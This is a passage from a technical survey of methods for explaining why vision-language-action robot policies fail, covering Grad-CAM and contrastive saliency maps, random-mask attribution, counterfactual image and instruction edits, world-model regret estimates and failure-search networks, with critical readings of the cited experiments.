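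*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sorts saliency-map methods into three groups. Gradient methods calculate how the output would respond to a tiny change in the image. Perturbation methods change the image and run the network again. Attention methods display the weights with which a network mixes information from different positions. Of the 32 saliency-map works in the survey, 15 use attention and 10 use perturbation. Researchers developed gradient and perturbation methods mostly for image classifiers, so they need some changes to work on a policy that outputs movements.

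### Grad-CAM

The best-known gradient method comes from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*. It was designed for convolutional networks, whose layers consist of many filters. Each filter k produces a feature map Aₖ, a grid of numbers that are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs in the image. Let y be the network's score for one class, such as "cat". Grad-CAM measures how much each filter matters for that score by averaging the gradient over the Z positions of the grid:

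αₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ ∂y / ∂Aₖ(i, j)

It then adds up the feature maps with these weights and sets negative totals to zero:

map = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ )

Suppose one filter has the value 4 at the cat's position and a weight of 0.5, while another has the value 6 at a window and a weight of −0.3. The map shows 2 at the cat and 0 at the window, because negative values such as −1.8 are set to zero. The map therefore shows only evidence for the class. It is also coarse, with 14 × 14 cells for the networks in the paper. If the camera image is 224 pixels wide, each cell is 16 pixels wide, which may span more than the two centimetres by which the gripper missed the rim.

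The score y can be any output that has a gradient, such as a word in a caption or a value computed from a robot's action. VLAs mostly use transformers, which cut the image into patches, and the grid of patches can replace the feature map. In *Beyond performance*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2025) applied a modified Grad-CAM to Octo, an open robot policy that did badly in an industrial simulation although the scene differed little from its training data. They concluded that Octo had trouble both with the changed images and with connecting the instruction to the scene.

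### Masking parts of the image

The simplest perturbation method covers one patch of the image at a time, runs the network again and records how far the score falls. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM produced very similar maps with a small fraction of the computation, since it needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

Gradients and masking can still disagree. If the score has levelled off near its maximum, the gradient is close to zero, yet covering the whole object would sharply lower the score. Masking one patch at a time can also miss a cause. If two cameras show the bowl, covering it in one view may change nothing, because the policy still receives the other view.

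### Why this output rather than that one

An ordinary Grad-CAM map shows which parts of an image led a network to predict a class. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues, 2020) changes Grad-CAM to show which parts led the network to predict class P rather than class Q. For a photograph of a spoonbill, the ordinary map covers the bird's body, but the map for "why spoonbill, rather than flamingo?" highlights the neck, which is longer and S-shaped in flamingos.

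The method replaces the class score y with a loss J that measures how far the network's output is from Q. For classes, J is the cross-entropy −log p(Q). Its derivative with respect to the score of class i is p(i), minus 1 if i is Q. When the network is almost certain of P, p(P) is close to 1 and all other probabilities are close to 0, so the gradient is nearly that of

y(P) − y(Q)

A contrastive map is then a map of the difference between two scores. Whatever raises both scores equally, such as feathers, cancels out.

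A foil that is too different from the fact adds nothing to the explanation. For a photograph of a bull mastiff, "rather than a golf ball" and "rather than a minibus" both highlight the dog's face, as do most of the 999 possible foils. Only a similar class, such as a boxer, gives a more specific answer, the snout. For a robot, "why did the gripper close here rather than at the rim?" should be more informative than "why did the gripper close here rather than at the far end of the table?"

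*Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks* (2022) calls this method Contrast-CAM and distinguishes it from a counterfactual version of Grad-CAM, which reverses the sign of the gradient to show what would weaken the predicted class. The counterfactual version does not specify an alternative class, so it cannot separate the evidence against a flamingo from the evidence against any other class.

Prabhushankar and colleagues also covered numerical outputs, which matter more for robots. They took a network that rates image quality from 0 to 1 and used the squared error as J. The network rated a distorted picture of a lighthouse at 0.58. The map for "why 0.58, rather than 0.75?" highlighted distortions in the lighthouse itself, while the map for "rather than 1?" added the cliff and parts of the sky. The paper shows a few maps that look plausible but doesn't measure whether the highlighted regions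 lowered the rating.

### Policies that output action tokens

A policy such as OpenVLA, which scores 256 bins for every number in the action, is close to a classifier. Suppose the forward movement fell in bin 120, and bin 150 would have carried the gripper to the rim. The quantity to explain is

d = score(bin 120) − score(bin 150)

The ratio of the two probabilities is exp(d), so d = 2 means the policy was about 7.4 times as likely to choose bin 120 as the other bin. The engineer can compute the gradient of d with respect to the image patches, or mask patches and record how d changes.

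Language models also choose among tokens, and researchers have tested this approach more thoroughly there. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explained the difference d between the scores of a wrong word and a better one. It used layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides d among the activations of the layer below, then repeats this down to the input, so that each input token gets a share. Tokens with a positive share pushed the model towards the wrong word, and those with a negative share pushed it towards the better one.

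Their procedure for choosing the pair can also be used for robots. The fact in the pair is the earliest token at which the output leaves a correct course. The foil is the highest-ranked alternative that leads to a correct result when substituted for the fact. They also required d to exceed 1, because rounding error alone can shift it by about 0.5.

The token method keeps the policy's real preference between two options, but it loses several other things:

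- The score of one bin ignores its neighbours, although bins 150 and 151 mean almost the same movement. Comparing the total probability of bins 118 to 122 with that of bins 148 to 152 is more sensible.
- Each map explains one number in one action. If the gripper is off diagonally, the error is spread over several tokens, and each later token depends on the ones before it.
- A miss of two centimetres may add up from many small deviations. Every single d could then stay below 1, and no token would qualify as the place where the run went wrong.

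### Policies that denoise an action chunk

Diffusion and flow policies have no action bins to compare, and the probability of an action chunk is hard to compute. *ATHENA* (2026), a method for selecting robot training data, handles the same problem in the flow policy π0 by replacing the probability with a surrogate that is easier to differentiate. For an attribution map, the squared error from the image-quality example can serve as the surrogate.

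Write the chunk as A = G(o, z), where o is the image and z the logged noise, and let F be the foil, a chunk that closes the gripper around the rim. The distance between them is

D(o) = ‖G(o, z) − F‖²

The engineer keeps z and F fixed and calculates how D changes with each pixel x of the image:

∂D/∂x = 2 · (A − F) · ∂G/∂x

The dot product measures only how much a pixel moves the chunk along the line between fact and foil. If the error was forwards, a pixel that would shift the gripper sideways scores zero. The gradient has to pass back through all the denoising steps, ten in π0.5, which takes a lot of memory. Masking avoids this because it needs only forward passes.

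*STAR* (2026) uses a similar method without a foil. It averages the actions in a chunk, holds the direction of that average fixed, and takes the gradient of the action's component in that direction. The resulting map shows which image regions support the movement the policy chose. Replacing the direction with A − F makes the map contrastive.

This method gives less information than the token method. D measures how different two movements are but not how likely the policy was to choose the foil, so the engineer still has to draw many samples and count how often the foil occurs. Units also distort D. In metres, a miss of two centimetres adds 0.0004 to D, while a gripper command of 1 instead of 0 adds 1, which is 2,500 times as much. The engineer should first rescale each dimension or leave out those irrelevant to the question. Timing also distorts D, since the same grasp performed one step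 later counts as a different chunk.

The source of the foil also limits what the map can explain. If F is another sample from the same image, the image can't account for the difference between A and F, because only the noise differed. The map then shows which parts of the image the chunk depends on, given this particular noise vector. If F comes from a successful run under different lighting, the image may account for the difference, and the map can suggest which part of the image is responsible.

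### VisionMask: learning a mask for each action

Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, trained a second network to produce the maps. Their system, VisionMask, explains agents that learned by trial and error to choose among K actions. For each image, it outputs K masks, one per action, and each mask gives every pixel a value between 0 and 1. Where a mask's values are low, a plain background replaces the image.

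Let a be the action that the agent chose, and let z(i, j) be the agent's score for action j when it receives the image under mask i. Apart from a constant factor, the main training loss has two terms:

L₁ = −log [ exp z(a, a) / Σⱼ exp z(a, j) ]

L₂ = −log [ exp z(a, a) / Σᵢ exp z(i, a) ]

L₁ is low when the agent, given only what the mask for action a leaves visible, scores a above the other actions. L₂ is low when a scores higher under its own mask than under the masks for the other actions. A third term is low when the agent scores all actions about equally given only the parts the mask removed. A fourth keeps the masks small, because otherwise a mask that showed the whole image would do well.

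Zuo and colleagues tested VisionMask on five video games and a driving simulator. The agent chose the same action from the masked image as from the full one in 87.8% to 99.6% of cases, depending on the environment, and VisionMask beat all five competing methods in every environment. The most similar competitor also learns masks but treats all the rejected actions as one group. It scored 1.1 to 8.5 points lower, which suggests that contrasting individual actions helps, although the two methods also limit mask size differently. VisionMask's advantage was smallest in the driving simulator, where it scored 98.1% and an older method that requires no training scored 97.6%.

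Zuo and colleagues also tested different fillers for the hidden pixels. They measured how quickly the agent's probability for its action rose as they revealed the pixels in order of importance. On *Super Mario Bros*, this score was 67.5 with a plain background as the filler, 56.9 with blurring and 51.7 with black. The choice of filler can also change a map made by masking camera images.

Robot manipulation differs greatly from these tests. The agents had a short list of actions, whereas a single OpenVLA action has 256⁷ possible values, or about 7 × 10¹⁶, so learning one mask per action is infeasible. An engineer could sort sampled chunks into a few outcomes, such as "closes at the rim" and "closes short", and learn a mask for each. But the training needs a differentiable score for every outcome, which diffusion policies don't provide. A kitchen also has no standard empty background to fill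 in the masked regions, and the mask network must be retrained whenever the policy changes.

### Random masks on a robot policy

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, adapted masking to VLAs without training anything new. They tested it on π0.5 with three cameras, each of whose images the model divides into 16 × 16 patches, or 768 patches in total. Their interventional significance score works as follows:

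1. Run the policy on the unaltered images and store the action a*.
2. Leave each patch sharp with probability p, and otherwise replace it with a blurred version.
3. Run the policy on the altered images and compute the squared change in the action, δₖ = ‖aₖ − a*‖².
4. Repeat this with N random masks, and give patch i the score

S(i) = 1 / (N(1 − p)) · Σₖ (1 − mₖ(i)) · δₖ

Here mₖ(i) is 1 if patch i was sharp in mask k and 0 if it was blurred, so the sum includes only the runs with patch i blurred. Since a patch is blurred with probability 1 − p, the average of S(i) over many draws equals the expected change in the action when patch i is blurred and each of the others is randomly blurred or left sharp. Blurring many patches at once can also reveal redundant cues, which masking one patch at a time misses.

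With N = 100, computing the score takes 5.18 seconds per decision, compared with 0.079 seconds for running the policy alone. This is too slow to use while the robot moves but fast enough for diagnosis. Testing all 768 patches separately would take about eight times as many runs. To save time on long recordings, Zhang and colleagues compute maps only at intervals and interpolate between them.

Anyone who copies the method should check what p means. In the algorithm, p is the chance that a patch stays sharp, so the recommended p = 0.3 blurs 70% of the image. But p is called the mask ratio in the results, which would mean that 30% is blurred. The algorithm also doesn't fix the sampling noise, so the engineer should reuse the logged noise in every run.

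The squared change in the action is a proxy for the change in the policy's whole distribution. The proxy is exact for two Gaussian distributions with means μ₁ and μ₂ and the same fixed spread σ, because their Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, equals ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² / 2σ². A flow policy need not be Gaussian, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the score can fail when a policy has several ways of acting. For example, if blurring a patch makes the tool go left around an obstacle instead of right, δₖ is large even though both routes may be fine.

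The score also has a large constant part because every patch receives credit for changes that the other blurred patches caused, so the scores can be nearly equal across the image. RISE, an older method that uses random masks, had this problem in the VisionMask experiments. Its maps scored between 0.5 and 2 on a scale where 100 means a few pixels hold all the importance, while the other methods scored from 48 to 98. Ranking the patches is therefore safer than reading the raw values.

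### The nuisance mass ratio

Zhang and colleagues turn each map into a single number by dividing the image into three regions. One contains the robot arm and gripper, and another contains the objects of the task and the surfaces that support them. Everything else is nuisance, including walls, reflections and objects unrelated to the task. The nuisance mass ratio is the share of the most important patches that lie in the nuisance region:

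NMR@k = (top k% of patches that are nuisance) / (all top k% of patches)

The ratio would be close to 0 for a perfect policy and about equal to the nuisance region's share of the image for a map with no information, so the same ratio can be good for one camera and poor for another. In a jar-closing task with altered backgrounds, the ratio was between 0.02 and 0.15 for the wrist camera and between 0.24 and 0.56 for the front camera.

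To test whether the ratio predicts success, they fine-tuned π0.5 on 3,600 simulated demonstrations of 18 tasks, then ran it on those tasks and 23 new ones, with 25 attempts per task for each of five random seeds. The policy succeeded in 59% of attempts at the trained tasks, 29% at new tasks that resembled them, and 17% at unfamiliar ones. Across all 205 combinations of task and seed, the correlation between NMR@10 and the success rate was −0.77. The ratio is computed without using the outcomes, yet it accounts for about 59% of the variation in success rate.

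It may be less useful in practice. Zhang and colleagues tried five values of k and highlighted the one with the strongest correlation, although the others were also negative. The 205 points come from only 41 tasks. More importantly, the calculation pools trained and new tasks. Fine-tuning on a task may both raise the success rate and concentrate the policy on the right objects, so the correlation might partly reflect the difference between the two groups. Calculating it within the 23 new tasks would be a better test. The lay summary of *Embodied Interpretability* refers to success in "new environments", but the experiment varied tasks and object positions within one simulator, with one model.

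Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the maps follow the policy's behaviour. They altered the nuisance regions of 1,000 episodes with new textures, shapes or patches, and measured how closely changes in the action correlated with changes in the map. The correlations were 0.78, 0.64 and 0.72, against 0.64, 0.49 and 0.56 for maps of attention weights. This comparison somewhat favours their method, because they compute the score from changes in the action. The attention weights also came from the image encoder, which runs before the network combines the image with the instruction, so they could hardly reflect the task.

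A physical robot would also need a segmentation network to mark the nuisance regions, because only the simulator supplies exact outlines of every object. The network's errors would carry over into the ratio.

### Sensible maps and robust policies

People often treat a map that highlights the right objects as evidence that a policy is sound. For example, *WorldGuide* (2026) shows attention weights that fall on grippers and object handles and says they explain the model's "strong generalization across diverse scenes and tasks".

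Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Visual Domain Robustness in Behaviour Cloning via Saliency-Guided Augmentation*, give a reason to doubt that a policy with sensible-looking saliency maps is robust. Their method, RoboSaGA, blends random pictures into the training images, more strongly where saliency is low, so that the policy learns to cope with changed surroundings. They compared three kinds of policy on a task in which two arms pass a hammer between them. The simplest policy, which uses only the current observation, had the most sensible-looking maps, and one camera's map highlighted the handle of the box. When the background changed, this policy succeeded in at most 5% of attempts with every training method they used. Diffusion Policy's maps were harder to interpret, yet it reached 58% with RoboSaGA.

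The comparison covers a few example images, and the policies differ in more than their maps. Diffusion Policy also did far better with the original background, at 89% against 46%. The maps are computed from the image encoder's output, so they don't show how the rest of the policy uses it. The result refutes the idea that a sensible map guarantees robustness, but it doesn't show that odd-looking maps are a good sign.

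Zhuang and colleagues' results suggest that a good policy might have an odd map for one camera because it is using another input. While the robot fitted a nut onto a peg, the map for the front camera missed both objects, but the map for the wrist camera covered the peg and the hole. The policy also receives the position, orientation and opening of the gripper and, in some designs, earlier images. An engineer should therefore examine the maps for all the cameras together, and not conclude from one map that the policy ignored the target.

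The saliency maps do contain useful information. When a physical arm put a toy into a cup, changed backgrounds and added clutter lowered its success rate by an average of 71 points after ordinary training. Blending in random pictures evenly during training reduced the drop to 18 points, and using the maps to guide the blending reduced it to 5.

Maps are most convincing alongside a test of behaviour. Wang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Extractor or Decision Maker*, trained one policy to reach for a mug and another to reach for a box of spam in the same scenes. The map of each policy's image encoder highlighted the object that policy had to reach. In a separate pick-and-place task on a physical arm, they trained a new policy on top of an encoder from a different task in similar scenes. The success rate fell from 100% to 0% for a diffusion policy and from 70% to 0% for a simpler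 one. The swap confirms that the encoders had specialised in their tasks, which the maps only suggested.

*VLA-Trace* (2026) applies the same principle to attention maps. It masks the target object, the gripper, the robot's body or the background, and checks whether the policy still succeeds. If the policy succeeds without a region, that region is a poor explanation of the action, even if its attention weights are high.

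### How often a contrastive map explains a failure

In experiments on language models, this kind of explanation was available for only a minority of failures. Tan and colleagues collected 926 failures of small models on tests of instruction following, mathematics, programming and the use of software tools. They found a suitable pair of tokens for about 196 of them. The share was 41% in mathematics and 17% to 21% in the other three areas. The remaining cases often had no single wrong token, or no alternative that led to a correct answer.

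Tan and colleagues report that, among failures with a suitable pair, a map of the input was informative in most cases outside mathematics, while more of the mathematics failures remained unexplained. Most commonly, the model gave too little weight to a relevant word, such as one in an instruction about commas. On average, hiding about two of the highest-ranked input tokens turned the model away from its error, which is good evidence that those tokens mattered.

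The share of usable failures could be higher for robots, because a robot often has many acceptable ways to grasp a bowl, so a foil should be easier to find. It could also be lower, because a robot's errors can build up over dozens of decisions, and then no single action chunk is the wrong one.

### Mapping the bowl failure

Before making a map, the engineer should blur all the camera images at action 80 and rerun the policy with the logged noise. Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which VLAs produced similar movements even with the images completely masked. If the gripper still closes in the same place, the image had little to do with the error, and any pattern in a map would be meaningless. The joint positions or a memorised movement are then more likely causes.

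If the chunk does change, the engineer needs a foil. A good choice is the closest sampled chunk that closes around the rim and succeeds when the robot executes it, or failing that, a chunk from a matching successful run. For each masked image o′, the engineer can compute where the new chunk lies between the foil F and the original chunk A:

t = (G(o′, z) − F) · (A − F) / ‖A − F‖²

The value of t is 1 for the original chunk and 0 for the foil, so 1 − t is the fraction of the error that the mask removed. The invented results below, which count only the position where the gripper closes, show why this differs from the plain squared change.

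| Blurred region | Where the gripper closes | Squared change | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection on the rim | 0.4 cm short | 2.56 cm² | 80% |
| Rim of the bowl | 2 cm short and 5 cm to the left | 25 cm² | 0% |
| Gripper | 2.5 cm short | 0.25 cm² | −25% |

The rim is almost ten times as important as the reflection when measured by squared change. The policy does need the rim to find the bowl, but that doesn't explain why the gripper closed short. The contrastive measure picks out the reflection instead. The nuisance mass ratio would also count the reflection as nuisance, but it wouldn't show whether the reflection pushed the gripper in the wrong direction. Combining random masks with a foil is an extrapolation from the published methods, and none of the robot studies above tested it.

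Computing the map for ten decisions around the start of the failure, with 20 noise vectors each, would take about 17 minutes at the speed Zhang and colleagues measured. The engineer should then repeat the computation with new random masks, because patches that rank high only the first time probably did so by chance. Making the same map for a successful run at the same stage of the grasp would also help. If the reflection has just as much influence in that run, it doesn't explain why only one of the runs failed.

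If the map instead highlights the rim and the gripper, as a person might expect, the policy may still have misjudged the distance to the rim. An attribution map shows which pixels affected the action, but not what the network computed from them, so correct and incorrect distance estimates can produce the same map. If the map highlights the reflection, the engineer can switch off the lamp and run the robot again, which replaces the blurred patches with a real camera image.

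## Changing the scene or the instruction and running the policy again

Switching off the lamp and running the robot again is a counterfactual test. The engineer changes one thing, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the outcome changes. A counterfactual explanation, such as "the robot would have grasped the bowl if the lamp had been off", names the smallest change that turns the failure into a success.

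Running the policy on an edited camera frame tests only one decision, and several of the methods below have the same limit. A better action at one decision does not guarantee that the whole run will succeed. Confirming that requires running the policy on a robot or in a simulator.

### Minimal edits to an image

Researchers in computer vision use the same idea to explain image classifiers. Suppose a classifier f labels a photograph x as "not smiling". The task is to find an edited photograph x′ that minimises

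L(x′) = λ · error( f(x′), y′ ) + distance(x′, x)

where y′ is the label "smiling". The first term is small when the classifier gives the new label, a property called validity. The second is small when the edit is slight, which is called proximity. The weight λ balances the two. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, list plausibility as a third requirement: the edited image has to look like a real one.

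Without plausibility, the search tends to find an adversarial example, a faint pattern of pixel changes that imperceptibly flips the label. Such an edit is valid and very close to the original, but it exposes a weakness of the network and reveals nothing about smiles. Similarly, an invisible pattern might make a robot policy close the gripper at the rim, and the engineer would learn nothing about the lamp.

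The usual remedy is to make the edit with a diffusion model, which has learned what real images look like. The model adds noise to the photograph until the details disappear but the layout remains, then removes the noise step by step. At each step, the classifier shifts the model's noise estimate ε:

ε̂ = ε(xₜ, t) − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ∇ log p(y′ | xₜ)

Here xₜ is the noisy image at step t, and ᾱₜ measures how much of the original image it still contains. The gradient points towards images that the classifier would label y′, so denoising ends in a realistic image with the new label. But ordinary classifiers work badly on noisy images, and methods differ mainly in how they handle this. DiME estimates a clean image at every step, which takes about 1,800 steps per edit. DVCE stabilises the classifier's gradient and needs only one pass.

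Oueslati and colleagues instead build a small predictor of named concepts, such as "smiling", into the diffusion model itself. A user switches a concept on, and a mask limits the edit to the regions that matter for it. On photographs of faces, this flipped the label in 97.9% of cases, compared with 99.8% for a version of DVCE, but changed the pixels 31% less.

Their test with beards shows how an edit can go wrong. When they tried to add beards to photographs of women, the DVCE version added one in 75% of cases, often with visible artefacts. Their own method added one in only 1.3%, because the model reproduces the correlations in its training photographs, where bearded women are rare. When they changed the concept "male", the method also removed make-up. An image editor that removes a lamp's reflection from a kitchen scene could likewise darken the table, because lamp reflections and brightly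 lit tables usually appear together in photographs.

### An early robot version

In *Why did I fail?*, Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro (2022) looked for the nearest successful situation instead of the nearest image. In their main example, a robot drops one cube onto another. They described each attempt by the upper cube's offset from the lower one in two directions, the drop height, the colours of both cubes, and whether the upper cube stayed on top.

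The method has three steps:

1. Simulate 20,000 drops with random offsets, heights and colours. Because the values are random, no hidden factor can create a false link between them and the result.
2. Learn a causal Bayesian network, a graph of which variables influence which, with a probability table for each. The offsets and the height affected success, and the colours did not. With five intervals for each offset and seven for the height, there are 175 combinations, each with its own success probability.
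3. After a failure, check all the combinations that are one interval away, then those that are two intervals away, and so on. Stop at the first one with a success probability above 0.8.

In one example, the robot dropped the cube from a height of 5 cm, 1.5 cm off centre, and the model predicted a 58% chance of success. Lowering the drop by one interval, to between 3.2 and 4.5 cm, raised this to 91%, so the explanation was that the robot had released the cube too high. Moving the cube one interval towards the centre would also have worked, so the explanation the robot gives depends on the order in which the search tries the variables. Dividing the variables into different intervals could also change the explanation, because "nearest" means the fewest interval steps.

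Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro tested the simulated probabilities with 180 drops on each of two physical robots. By their measure, the match between predictions and reality was 71% on one robot and 69% on the other, and 72% in a second task, dropping a ball into a container. The largest errors in the cube task came at greater heights, because real cubes began to fall off at drops of around 2 or 3.5 cm, lower than in the simulation. The recommended interval of 3.2 to 4.5 cm is in that range, so a real cube might still have fallen off after the robot followed its own explanation.

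The method explains the physics of the task, not the policy. For the bowl, it would show that the gripper closed two centimetres short, which the engineer already knows. To find out why the policy closed it there, the engineer has to change the policy's input.

### Edited camera images

*Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) estimates how a change to the scene would affect a policy before anyone makes the change. Red teaming means deliberately searching for a system's weaknesses. The paper's system, RoboART, starts with ordinary camera images from the beginning of runs and uses the image model Imagen 3 to edit them according to a written request, such as adding a black trash can at the edge of the mat. Imagen makes four versions of each edit, and a vision-language model, Gemini Pro 1.5, picks the one that best matches the request or rejects them all.

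RoboART doesn't run the policy to the end on the edited images. It measures how unusual they are from the policy's point of view. The policy converts each image o into an internal vector φ(o), and the anomaly score is the distance to the most similar ordinary image:

s(o) = min over ordinary images oᵢ of [ 1 − cos( φ(o), φ(oᵢ) ) ]

In the experiments, RoboART averages the distances to the five or ten nearest images. It then sets a threshold so that the share of ordinary images below it equals the policy's known success rate. For a policy that succeeds 65% of the time, about 35% of ordinary images count as anomalies. The predicted success rate after a change is the share of edited images below the threshold. If 90 of 100 edited images are above the threshold, the predicted success rate is 10%.

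Majumdar and colleagues tested this on a physical arm with two diffusion policies trained on more than 3,000 demonstrations of grasping. They made 12 changes to the scene: three lighting colours, three table colours, four added objects, a person near the table, and a different table height. Each policy made at least 20 attempts under each change, for more than 500 in total. The predicted and measured success rates differed by 0.10 on average for one policy and 0.19 for the other. A rate measured in 20 attempts has an uncertainty of roughly 0.19, so part of the larger error may come from the measurements.

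The predictions also put the changes in roughly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.8 and 0.7. Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut one policy's success from about 65% to about 10%, while a person beside the table made little difference. Someone who knew that the training data contained many object positions might have expected the person to matter more than the table's height.

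These results are compatible with those of Agia and colleagues, whose detectors of unfamiliar images raised false alarms on successful runs. Those detectors had to judge individual runs, whereas RoboART estimates an average over 100 images of the same change, so errors on single images can cancel out. Its estimates therefore help an engineer choose which changes to test on the robot, but they are weak evidence about why one particular run failed.

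Majumdar and colleagues used RoboART's predictions to choose which new demonstrations to collect for retraining. They collected about 100, an hour's work, for each of the three changes rated worst: blue light, a different table height and a blue table. After further training, the policy's success under those changes rose by a factor of two to seven. It also rose by a factor of two to five under other lighting and table colours, for which they had collected no new data.

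RoboART can test only changes that are visible in an image, so it can't test the effect of making an object heavier. The edits also have flaws. When Imagen changes the lighting, the shadows stay as they were, and an added object can have a different shape in the overhead and wrist images because Imagen edits them separately.

### Distance readings and a cardboard box

Mobile robots often use LiDAR, a sensor that measures the distance to the nearest object in many directions. In *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning-Controlled Mobile Robots using 2D LiDAR*, Remman and Lekkas (2025) used the TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot whose network takes in 180 of these distances and outputs a forward speed and a turning speed. The network learned by trial and error and isn't generative, but their explanation method needs only its inputs and outputs.

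An existing tool that changes each distance separately produced readings that looked like noise. In a real room, neighbouring distances usually belong to the same object, and no arrangement of furniture would produce such a pattern. Remman and Lekkas solved this by editing the room instead of the readings. They place virtual circles and rectangles around the robot and calculate the distance cᵢ to them in each direction i. If the original distance was bᵢ, the new reading is

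dᵢ = min(bᵢ, cᵢ)

because the sensor detects whichever object is closer. A genetic algorithm keeps the arrangements that bring the robot's speeds closest to the requested range, combines and randomly alters them, and repeats this for up to 100 generations.

In the first test, the goal was straight ahead and the way was clear. Remman and Lekkas asked what would make the robot reverse, and the algorithm suggested an obstacle directly in front of it. They put a cardboard box there, and the robot began by reversing, as predicted. This is strong evidence because the test used a real object instead of an edited input.

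The second test shows the limit of changing one action, because the algorithm correctly predicted the robot's first action but not how the rest of the run would go. The robot was reversing, with a large box in front of it. The researchers asked what would make it drive forward, hoping that it would crash. Oddly, the algorithm suggested adding another obstacle. With a second, smaller box in place, the robot did move forward at first, but then manoeuvred back and forth and drove around both boxes.

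In both physical tests, Remman and Lekkas set the weight on similarity to the original scene to zero, so the algorithm looked for any change that worked rather than the smallest one. They tried each arrangement only once. The test with the box confirms that an obstacle makes this robot reverse, but it doesn't establish how large or close the obstacle has to be.

### Rewording the instruction

Instructions are the easiest input to change, and changing one word can sometimes make a policy fail. Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, ran π0.5 in LIBERO on 50 layouts for each phrasing. It succeeded in every run with "switch on the stove" but in 2% with "switch on the hot plate". Even everyday phrasing could fail, as the policy succeeded in 6% of runs with "turn on the stove" and 100% with "fire up the stove". On another benchmark, the older policy π0 succeeded in 69% of runs when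 the instruction mentioned a "purple eggplant" and in 8% when the instruction omitted "purple", even though its training had included reworded instructions.

Some wording changes had consistent effects across tasks. Replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered π0's success rate by 19 percentage points and π0.5's by 56. The effect of adding "purple" varied, raising π0's success rate by 61 points on one task and lowering it by 30 on another. Changing "Pepsi" to "pepsi" raised success by 44 points, which suggests that the policy is sensitive to how the text is split into tokens and not only to the meaning of the words. Adding "black" before "bowl", a natural clarification, lowered π0.5's success rate by 20 points.

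Watts and Cui tested 426 pairs of phrasings for π0.5 and counted a difference if it was at least 18 points with p < 0.05. They did not correct for the number of tests, and they note that about 21 pairs would pass the p-value threshold by chance. Among tasks from the policy's fine-tuning data, 44% of the pairs showed a difference, far more than chance can explain. Among other tasks, only 5% did, which is about what chance would produce. Chance cannot plausibly explain the gap between the 100% and 2% results, which come from 50 runs each.

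The policy seems to have memorised phrasings in its fine-tuning data. On tasks from that data, deliberately convoluted instructions lowered success from 97% to 47%, whereas on the other tasks, plain, natural and convoluted instructions gave 52%, 50% and 48%. A policy whose success doesn't depend on the wording may understand all three versions, or the words may barely affect it. An engineer can tell these apart by giving the policy a random sentence. *LIBERO-PRO* found that nonsensical instructions left some earlier policies' success unchanged, while *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) found that random sentences reduced the success of all four policies it tested on LIBERO. Because the result varies between policies, the engineer should run this test on the one that failed.

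Watts and Cui also used their results to build a fix that leaves the policy unchanged. They collected 5,453 scored phrasings from 228 tasks. The score was the success rate in simulation for eight tasks and, for the rest, the error in the gripper command compared with recorded demonstrations, a rougher measure whose correlation with success was 0.54. A language model condensed the scores into 10 to 20 rules, such as "keep 'plate', not 'dish'". Before each run, another language model rewrites the user's instruction to follow the rules, which takes about 4 to 20 seconds.

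On 12 tasks that were not used to derive the rules, rewriting the instructions improved π0's success rate by 16% to 27% relative to a base of about 25%, which is only four to seven percentage points. For π0.5, a similar set of rules raised success from 93.6% to 97.8% on fine-tuning tasks and made no difference on other tasks. All of these results come from simulation. Watts and Cui do not explain why one word matters so much, so a successful rewording identifies the instruction as a cause of the failure without explaining how the network went wrong.

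### Replacing the action

Changing the policy's inputs can't show whether a better action was available at all. Perhaps the bowl was so slippery that no grasp would have held it. Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *WhatIf*, propose answering this with a learned world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change after an action. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Infer the physical situation from what happened. If a block moved only a little when the robot pushed it, it was probably heavy or the table was rough. The situation ξ also includes the random disturbances of that particular run.
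2. Keep ξ fixed and replace the robot's actions with others.
3. Predict the outcome of each alternative.

The result is a single number, the regret:

R = max over a of average[ J(ξ, a) − J(ξ, a_F) ]

Here a_F is the sequence of actions the robot took, a is an alternative, and J adds up the reward along the predicted run. The average is taken over the situations consistent with what happened. If R is above zero, some other sequence would have done better, so the choice of action was at fault. If R is zero, no other sequence would have done better, and the engineer should look at the object, the gripper or the task. Even when R is positive, the best alternative may still fail, so the engineer should check whether it completes the task.

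Yang and colleagues reduce errors by adding the predicted difference between the two actions' outcomes to the real outcome, so any error that affects both predictions equally cancels out.

But recorded runs can't fully verify the answer. Suppose two ways of grasping a bowl each succeed half the time. They might succeed in the same situations, so that switching grasps never rescues a failed run, or the second might succeed exactly when the first fails, so that switching always does. The robot tries only one grasp in each situation, so its logs would look the same either way. Yang and colleagues prove a general version of this, so the answer depends on the structure they build into the model as well as on the data.

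A simulator avoids the problem because it can restore the exact state and try the other grasp. Yang and colleagues plan to evaluate their method in one, but their paper gives only the design of the experiments, so the accuracy of the estimated regret is still unknown. An engineer with a good simulator can already restore the state at action 80 and try many grasps directly. If none of them lifts the bowl, the policy's choice at that point did not cause the failure, though an earlier choice may have.

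### Searching many changes at once

An engineer often doesn't know which change to test. A kitchen can have thousands of combinations of lighting, colours and objects, too many to test one by one. *RoboMD* (Sagar, Duan and colleagues, 2024) trains a second network to search for the conditions under which a robot policy fails.

They first run the policy under a limited set of changes and label each run as a success or failure. A network then converts each run's image and a short description into a vector of 512 numbers. For two runs at distance d from each other, the training loss is

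d, if both succeeded or both failed
max(0, m − d), if only one of them succeeded

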